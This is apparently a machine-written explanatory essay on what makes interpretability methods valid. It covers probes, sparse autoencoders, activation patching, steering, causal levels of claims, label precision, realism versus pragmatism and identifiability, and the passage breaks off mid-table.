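# What makes an interpretability method valid, and what its explanations can mean

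## What interpretability methods produce and how they have been judged

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. The field exists because developers don't program a modern AI system's abilities by hand. They design a training process, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Some interpretability tools highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered to the output. Others label a network's internal features, diagram how its parts connect, or describe its internal state in English. The results are explanations in the sense that people offer them as accounts of how a network gets from input to output. An explanation is valid to the degree that the evidence supports the claim someone makes with it, for a stated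 purpose. Researchers have disagreed for at least ten years about what that evidence should be.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation that runs in stages called layers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they differ from one input to the next. Each layer takes the activations from the previous one, combines them using its own weights and passes on the result.

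Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The running version of that list is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Then a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately; the individual units inside it are what people usually mean by neurons. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

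$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The final list is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have contributed, and a last step converts it into a probability for each possible next token. This is convenient for researchers, who can remove or replace one term of the sum and see what happens.

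Reading such a network neuron by neuron works badly, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature here is usually a direction in the space of activations, a particular mixture of many neurons, that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis because neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

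### What goes in and what comes out

Feature attribution starts from one input and one output, say a photograph and the label "cat", and scores each pixel for its contribution to that output. For text, it scores words instead. Many versions use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The user sees the scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Another well-known version, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the original. The scores describe only the input, so a map that highlights the cat's ears doesn't show what the network's layers computed from them.

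A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, a researcher collects that layer's activations on many words, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. The result is an accuracy figure. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

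Probes find only what their makers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of concepts in advance. An SAE is a second network, and its training data are a great many activations from one place in the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

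Here $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and $D$ turns that list back into an activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The researcher gets a dictionary and, for any input, a short list of active entries. A person or a language model then names each entry by describing what the passages that activate it most have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that nothing in this training rewards readability, so a dictionary of unreadable directions would score just as well.

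Ablation and activation patching interfere with a network's computation. In ablation, the researcher picks a component, sets its contribution to zero or to its average, and runs the network again. In patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. The result in both cases is a change in the output, which the researcher has to interpret.

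A circuit is a claim that a particular subset of a network's components and connections carries out a given behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset, while others trace the path from input to output for a single prompt. Šekrst and Geld describe a single-prompt example from 2025, in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph of active features included one for Texas, which became active before the model answered "Austin". The graph alone was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

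Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one from them, while the network runs.

Activation verbalizers, the newest family of methods, are language models that describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives an activation in the slot where a word would normally go and writes a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to reproduce the original activation. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related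 in meaning to the activation. The fluent English comes from an initial round of training on summaries and from a penalty for drifting away from that style. The texts also contain false statements, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentioned only his dynasty.

One of their experiments combines verbalizing with steering. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to mention a mouse instead, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering direction. The steering worked about half the time, and the second line most often ended in "mouse" or "house".

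A related design, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), takes activations together with a question in ordinary language and returns an answer.

### Why the output is hard to judge

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number in its calculation, whereas a neuroscientist cannot record every cell in a brain. But the record would contain billions of numbers, and nobody would understand it. An explanation has to leave out almost all of them, and there is no reference answer to show which simplified account is right. People can test a model that labels photographs because they know which photographs contain birds. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that testing an explanation in the same way would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning.

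One review uses heat maps for a picture of a bird to show why explanations are hard to judge. If a map highlights something odd, the network may really rely on it, or the network may be fine and the map wrong. A sensible-looking map is ambiguous too, since a flawed method applied to a flawed network can happen to highlight the bird. The review covers 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality, sorts the measures into 41 groups, and finds no agreed standard among them.

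A useful distinction in this literature is between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation the network performs, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors conflated the two, and invented an example to show how far they can differ. In their example, a system explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text, but it highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would put more trust in the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

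Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's approval of an explanation nor their improved performance counts as evidence of faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That seems right about judging by looking, but it doesn't rule out testing faithfulness with experiments such as the Texas swap. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from the real computation. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

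### The demand for rigour

Complaints about loose standards are older than most of the methods above. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He found that people wanted interpretability for several different reasons: to trust the model, to form hypotheses about causes in the world, to be confident that the model would work in new conditions, to inform human decision-makers, and to ensure fair treatment of the people affected.

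An explanation can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withheld the care that had kept asthma patients alive. To catch this, a doctor has to see how the model handles asthma, whereas someone contesting an automated decision needs reasons specific enough to dispute.

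Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives further information about a model but may not reveal how it works. People also explain their own decisions post hoc, and he warned that these explanations can mislead. For example, attributing admissions decisions to applicants' "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied might likewise produce, deliberately or not, "misleading but plausible explanations". He argued that anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

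Four years later, Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition had already misled the field. Their first example was heat maps. Earlier work had shown that several popular methods produce maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that has no access to the network. People find edges meaningful, so these maps tend to look right whatever the network is doing.

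Morcos and Leavitt also question explanations that give a single neuron an appealing label. In 2017 researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text-predicting network whose activity followed whether a passage was positive or negative. Others later ablated it, and the network's ability to classify sentiment barely changed. The neuron's activity did correlate with sentiment, but that correlation did not show that the network depended on the neuron. Morcos and Leavitt add that ablation cannot show whether the network needed to learn a part, because it removes the part from a network that trained with it in place.

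They accepted intuition as a source of ideas but wanted each idea turned into a prediction that could fail. In their example, the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The prediction "We should find feature-selective neurons" can be refuted, but it is weak because such neurons might exist and do nothing. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers accuracy. It is better still to predict that ablating neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and to compare this with a rival prediction that removing a direction spread over many neurons does more damage.

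Stephen Casper, then at MIT, made a similar complaint in 2023 from an engineer's point of view. He argued that researchers who look at their results and say what they seem to mean are treating hypotheses as conclusions. This favours methods that explain simple mechanisms, which people recognise easily. Cherry-picked examples favour methods that do well in the best case, while safety work needs methods that do well in the average or worst case. Quantitative measures don't solve the problem if each team invents its own, since a team can choose one that makes its technique look good. Casper also checked every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title. He found four and judged that none tied its method to anything of practical value, though this is a very small sample and searching by title is a crude way to select papers.

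Casper's own standard was usefulness, for example whether a tool helps people find a flaw that someone has planted in a network. But a tool can be useful without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter is useful and entirely unfaithful. Anyone who asks for better evaluation still has to say whether it should measure usefulness or faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in November 2026, write that its methods are still "often validated through intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Barez, argue that interpretability should be used alongside benchmark scores to assess models, but that this is possible only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove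 it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across repeated runs and the interpretation holds on inputs unlike those that suggested it. It is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do in conditions nobody has yet tried.

They explain why all three matter with a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a neuron which causes the masculine article. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or to males, which would mean it is applying ordinary grammar. Both readings fit every training sentence, but they predict different results for some new sentences, such as one about a female doctor. Until someone runs that test, the neuron doesn't support a charge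 of bias.

By these standards, Lee and colleagues find no current family of methods good enough. Of the four they rate, probing does best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two criteria. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the rest. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to compute its answer through human-chosen concepts, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Explanations from attention patterns fail on all three. These ratings are judgements, and another group might well rate the methods differently. The failing mark for SAEs has the strongest support. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

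## What an explanation claim can assert

Chat models refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Suppose a researcher looking for what inside a model produces these refusals finds a direction in its activations and reports that "this direction is the refusal feature". She might mean that activity along the direction is higher when the model refuses, that adding the direction makes the model refuse more often, or that the direction caused the model to refuse one particular prompt. She might also mean that the model has a single internal variable for refusal and that she has found it. Her sentence fits all four claims, but they need different evidence.

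### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should sort their claims into three levels defined by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. An associational claim describes what occurs together in an undisturbed system. An interventional claim describes what happens, on average, when someone changes part of the system. A counterfactual claim describes how a single past case would have gone if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

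Refusal is their running example. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refuses ($y = 1$) or complies ($y = 0$), and records the activations $h$ at some layer. She then asks whether knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

If it does, she can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. An earlier layer might detect that the prompt mentions weapons and, by separate routes, affect both her layer and the final answer. Her layer would then predict refusals very well without contributing to them.

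To make an interventional claim, she has to set the activations herself. Pearl writes this as $do(h := \tilde h)$, which means replacing $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and letting the rest of the network run as usual. She compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. An earlier layer can't explain a difference between them, because she chose the value. So she can say that changing the activations here changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts she tried. The model may have other routes to the same behaviour, so she can't call this *the* refusal mechanism. She also hasn't shown that the effect will hold on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. And if $\tilde h$ is a value the layer never takes naturally, the model may be refusing by a route it doesn't ordinarily use.

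A counterfactual claim is about one run. Say a jailbreak prompt $x_0$ has already got a harmful answer out of the model. The researcher looks for a replacement value such that

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = \text{refusal},$$

meaning that on this very prompt, with this one change, the model would have refused. If she finds one, she has learned something about that run and nothing, so far, about any other prompt.

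Joshi and colleagues think interpretability methods rarely support counterfactual claims. Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions of the case from what happened, make the change, and derive the result with those conditions held fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching performs only the second step.

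This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. In medicine, the background conditions are hidden, and a doctor can't rerun the same case without the drug. A network's output depends on its weights, the prompt and any random numbers the software uses to pick words. Someone who has all of these can repeat the run exactly except for a change to one activation. If the output is then "Rome", the model would have produced "Rome" with that change. The difficulty is real, though, when the counterfactual concerns a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused *if it had recognised the request as harmful*, a researcher needs to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and researchers usually don't know this.

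### Decodable and used

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question they are asking. For a probe, the estimand is how accurately some classifier $g$ of a given type can read a concept $c$ from the activations:

$$\max_g \; P\big(g(h) = c\big).$$

A claim that the model uses the concept has a different estimand. It concerns how the output changes when someone alters the part of the activation that carries $c$, written $h_{\parallel c}$:

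$$p\big(y \mid do(h_{\parallel c} := \tilde h)\big) \;\text{ compared with }\; p(y).$$

A probe can be highly accurate however small this effect is. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had relied on from a language model. They found that how accurately a probe could detect a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task. Yet papers often report a successful probe by saying that the model "encodes" the property, which most readers will take to mean that the model uses it.

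Steering results are easy to overinterpret in a similar way. If adding a direction makes a model more honest, the researcher has a way to change the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that the model has a variable for honesty and that the direction is that variable. The direction might mix honesty with several other things, or a different direction might work just as well. Joshi and colleagues say the stronger claim would need evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, changes little besides honesty, and combines with other interventions as a variable in a causal model should (the theory of causal abstraction makes this last requirement precise).

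They also tried to measure how common these mismatches are. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had a language model rate the level of evidence each claim's method could supply and the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording stronger than the method could support. For 12.4% the gap was two levels, such as when a probing result was stated as a claim about what a model encodes. Papers on circuit discovery had more mismatches than papers on practical applications.

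The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. The raters were instructed to place "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from". The share fell to 47% when they excused claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase like these. Seven language models rated the wording independently and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Joshi and colleagues warn that the study concerns language and is no evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. It does suggest that readers should look at a paper's experiment before its abstract to learn what it found.

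Explanations that use psychological words such as "knows" need stronger evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss the 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Its evidence was that a classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, found that such classifiers generalised badly. They also objected that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in ways appropriate to the belief's content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation and ran interventions to address whether the model uses the information.

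Williams and colleagues offer this as a case of philosophy improving experiments, and they give another from research on introspection. A 2025 Anthropic study tested whether models could report on states that the experimenters had injected into them. Lederman and Mahowald later distinguished two abilities that "the model can introspect" could refer to: noticing that *something* has interfered with one's internal state, and knowing *what* the injected state was about. They argued that the results showed only the first.

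### What a label says about a unit

Many explanations are labels on a neuron or an SAE entry, such as "lying" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction in the activations, and the content is what it stands for, such as a bridge. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that a label is a hypothesis about what the vehicle stands for.

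"This unit means X" has at least three readings. It may mean that the unit fires whenever X is present. It may mean that the unit fires only when X is present. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a researcher at Google DeepMind, quotes a well-known statement of this second reading as an ideal, in which each neuron in an image classifier "would fire only in the presence of a specific visual feature". Or it may mean that later layers use the unit as a signal for X, responding to its activity in a way that makes sense if X is present.

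Researchers usually choose a label by reading the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but this reveals little about any of the three. In an invented example, a collection holds 10,000 passages, and 1,000 of them contain a lie. A researcher reads the 50 passages that activate a certain unit most strongly, finds a lie in every one, and labels the unit "lying". The full counts are as follows.

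| | Contains a lie | No lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unit silent | 840 | 8,960 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision measures how far the unit fires only on lies. It is the share of the unit's active passages that contain a lie, or $160/200 = 0.8$. Recall measures how far the unit fires on lies in general. It is the share of lies on which the unit is active, or $160/1{,}000 = 0.16$. The unit therefore misses 84% of the lies, which examining the top 50 could not have shown.

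Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to do with the unit. Without knowing whether the unit is active, the chance that a passage contains a lie is 10%. If the unit is active, the chance rises to 80%, so it could be useful for selecting passages for a person to check. If the unit is inactive, the chance falls only to $840/9{,}800$, or about 8.6%. A safety team would be making a serious mistake if it took inactivity to mean that a passage contained no lie, even though the unit's best examples looked perfect.

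Precision also depends on the share of passages in the collection that contain a lie, so it can change even when the network doesn't. Suppose the unit still fires on 16% of lies and about 0.44% of honest passages, but only 100 of the 10,000 passages contain a lie. It now fires on 16 lies and about 44 honest passages, and its precision drops to roughly 0.27.

None of these figures shows that the network uses the unit to represent lying. The lies might mostly occur in dialogue, and later layers might use the unit only to predict a closing quotation mark. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which activations represent a property only if they meet three conditions. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must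 use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on the property. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent, so that copying the pattern into the model's activations on an input that lacks the property should make the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

For the lying unit, that means copying its activity into a passage where everyone is honest, then prompting the model to say whether the speaker told the truth. The label passes the test if the model now answers that the speaker lied. If the only effect is more quotation marks in the output, the label is wrong, however high its precision.

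A label that passes its tests can still name the wrong property. Joshi and colleagues note that if honest statements in a test set also tend to be formal, the results will support "honesty" and "formality" equally well. The two labels lead to different predictions only on inputs that have one property without the other. The same is true of the translation model that might have been tracking either doctors or males.

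Researchers might use a label to make other claims about a unit. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* collects five criteria that researchers use when they call a unit monosemantic, meaning that it has a single meaning: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description in words, plays one causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion without meeting another.

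### Are neurons already legible?

These distinctions bear on a current dispute. Much of the field works with SAEs because it believes individual neurons are hopelessly mixed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for mixed neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. They suggest that about 90% of poles do one main thing, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

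Earlier figures were much lower. A 2023 OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain part of the difference, but the criterion has changed too. The 2023 measure counted a neuron as interpretable if a short machine-written explanation could account for more than half of the variation in its activity. Under the new criterion, the things a neuron responds to must fit a single job. The invented lying unit could meet the new criterion and fail the old one, because it has a recognisable job but doesn't activate on most lies.

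Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the definition. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one main theme even though it doesn't fire only on the Titanic. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Another neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then came to include "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. The chain of associations is sensible, but if any such chain counts as one job, few neurons could fail to qualify as having one.

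The stronger part of Cammarata's argument is about why things share a neuron, which Cammarata considers the important question, and it doesn't depend on the percentage. Under superposition, a network packs unrelated things together because they don't interfere, so the groupings are arbitrary, whereas under recursive generalization each new thing grows out of something the neuron already did. These accounts imply different patterns of training, so Cammarata retrained image models and followed their least legible neurons to see which was right. The essay also re-examines the circuit that first gave superposition its name, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had thought the car was stored there for later neurons to retrieve. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, which is a claim about how the network uses the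 dog neurons rather than what they fire on.

The Titanic neuron shows how much a label based on a neuron's inputs can differ from one based on its outputs. An automated tool reported that the neuron had several unrelated functions. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was going to be "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it couldn't detect what the neuron was helping to predict.

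In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. The reply accepts that the work is careful and summarises a companion post in which Goodfire reports removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a type of model that uses only some of its parts for each word. This increased the model's error by only 2.9%. If so, weak activity matters little on average, and ignoring it when labelling neurons looks more reasonable. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare kind of text, and people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate rare and harmful behaviour.

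The reply therefore proposes tests on strange inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, and sequences with a random pattern that the model has to pick up from the prompt. It also suggests, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A label that holds on one collection of texts can fail on another, as the change in precision from 0.8 to 0.27 illustrates. The evidence supports the claim that most neurons in these models have a recognisable theme on the texts examined, but it doesn't yet support using the labels to make predictions about unusual texts.

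### Does a network contain an explanation?

Cammarata writes about neurons as real parts of a mechanism, which researchers can describe correctly or incorrectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this realist view in general terms. They argue that a network that performs well on unseen data must have picked up some structure during training, so its internal computations already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation".

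An explanation can be faithful to a network in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, two children can both get 300 for 25 × 12, one by adding 250 and 50 and the other by multiplying 100 by 3. Using the first child's method to explain the second child's answer would be only behaviourally faithful, because the second child took different steps.

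Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define the explanations that mechanistic interpretability should produce. They are:

- model-level: they concern the network itself, and leave aside the surrounding software that picks words or calls other tools;
- ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, so a story in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk would fail;
- causal-mechanistic: they give a chain of causes without gaps, so "the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" would fail;
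- falsifiable, as Lee and colleagues also require.

They call an explanation "valid" if it meets all four conditions. This use of the word is narrower than the one about evidence, since it concerns the kind of explanation being given. A circuit diagram can be the right kind of explanation and still have little evidence to support it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's best argument for realism adapts one from the philosophy of science. If theories that predict new observations were nowhere near the truth, their success would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this first to networks, whose success on new data suggests that their representations correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' accounts of networks. Suppose an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them. It would be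 an extraordinary coincidence if the account had nothing to do with how the network works.

The second application seems sound, but it supports only explanations that have passed demanding tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one example that might qualify, an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock), and they concede that some other explanations do less well layer by layer. They add that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion. They also say that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument doesn't show this. It would be a miracle for a wildly wrong account to predict everything, but two rather different accounts might both predict everything that anyone has checked. The problem of identifiability is whether the evidence singles out one of them.

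Pragmatists start from the people who want the explanation. The position has had a name in this field since at least *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020). Writing about medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) observe that researchers increasingly see explainability as something that varies with context, audience and purpose, rather than as a single property that someone could measure and optimise. Nyrup and five other colleagues revised the framework in 2026, and Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* gives their description of explanation as a "goal-directed, situated activity". A radiologist checking one scan and an engineer repairing the model are doing different things, so there is no reason to expect the same explanation to be best for both.

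The strongest case for pragmatism comes from other sciences. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the one true way to divide up living things. Interpretability researchers often write as if a network had a single correct set of parts. Different SAEs trained on the same activations can yield a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers treat this "feature splitting" as a defect because they assume that one set of features must be right. Williams and colleagues recommend dropping this assumption and judging each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

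Realists can accept much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do, since crude steering needs less precision than a safety guarantee. This is consistent with their realism because a purpose can determine which question someone asks without determining the answer. For example, one account of the heart can describe its chambers and valves and another its cells, and both can be true.

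Realists also object that false explanations can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter improves people's decisions even though it has no connection with the model's reasoning. Joshi and colleagues make a related objection to a purely pragmatic approach, such as the research programme a team at Google DeepMind has proposed. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if whatever produced the success persists when conditions change. They cite probes built on SAE features that worked on familiar data and failed when the data shifted.

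A pragmatist can answer that this is a poor choice of test. If people will rely on an explanation in new conditions, its usefulness includes how it performs there, and researchers should measure that. Calling the explanation "true" adds nothing to the measurement. A pragmatist who takes this view would run nearly the same experiments as a realist.

Pragmatists have the stronger position on how finely to divide a network, but they and realists still disagree about explanations that contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a real case in which two research groups studied small networks trained on the same mathematical task and produced what looked like two good explanations of the same model, but with incompatible mechanisms. The pluralism Williams and colleagues recommend works well for hearts and cells, where the accounts describe different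 levels. It helps less when two accounts disagree about the same steps at the same level. A pragmatist with no further use for the model could keep both accounts. A realist will say that at least one is wrong and look for an experiment to show which. The realist's policy seems better, since the network is available for any experiment anyone can think of.

### What simplicity can decide

When two explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or explains more observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such properties explanatory virtues and think they make an explanation more likely to be true. Their list includes accuracy on the data that prompted the explanation, success on later data (which they call fruitfulness), simplicity, and the ability to unify many observations.

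The virtues do settle some cases. A complete record of every multiplication a network performs on an input meets all four of the conditions above and is perfectly accurate. It is useless as an explanation because it compresses nothing, and simplicity is the virtue that rules it out. The virtues also discourage patching up a failed hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit would improve the score

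$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Suppose someone changes the label "lying" to "lying, except in fiction, and also closing quotation marks". Each addition makes the label more complex, so it has to earn its place by improving the fit.

But the score depends on how one measures complexity, and the usual measures can disagree. Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions, while conciseness counts the bits needed to write it down. Suppose one SAE explains an activation with 3 active entries from a dictionary of 1,000,000, and another explains it equally well with 5 entries from a dictionary of 1,000. The first explanation is more parsimonious. But naming an entry takes about 20 bits in the larger dictionary and about 10 in the smaller one, so the explanations take roughly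 60 and 50 bits, and the second is more concise. (This ignores how strongly each entry is active and the bits needed to store the dictionaries.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi think description length is the better measure for SAEs, but they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

It's also unclear why a simple account of a network should be more likely to be true. Training rewards a network for good outputs, even if the mechanism that produces them is messy. Training may tend to find simple mechanisms, but that claim needs its own evidence.

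In some cases, no measure of simplicity can decide between two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two smallest-possible explanations. Swapping matching parts of the model turns one explanation into the other, so any measure that treats those parts alike must score both equally. A simpler example is a network with two identical neurons, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. "Neuron A does it" and "neuron B does it" are equally short and fit the outputs equally well. The accurate explanation is that the two neurons are interchangeable, but a rule that always selected the shortest explanation would exclude it because it is longer.

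## When the evidence singles out one explanation

The model with two smallest-possible explanations in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is small enough to check by hand.

In a small network, the input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$. A researcher wants to know which circuit produces this behaviour. She tests a candidate by setting every unit outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. If she keeps only $A$, then $Y = A = X$, so the output is unchanged. The same is true if she keeps only $B$. If she keeps neither, the output is always 0, which is wrong when $X$ is 1. Two minimal circuits therefore pass the test, and they place the mechanism in different units.

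A question about a network is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer, up to differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant. With this test, "which circuit computes $Y$?" is not identifiable. Removing one unit at a time from the full network would mislead her in another way. Switching off $A$ changes nothing because $B$ still works, and the reverse is also true, so she might conclude that neither unit matters. (Real language models have backup pathways of this kind too.)

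She can learn more by forcing $A$ to 1 on every input. The full network then always outputs 1. The circuit containing only $B$ has no working $A$, so its output still follows $X$ and is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's, assuming $X$ is 1 half the time.

| Units in the circuit | Network undisturbed | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
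|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

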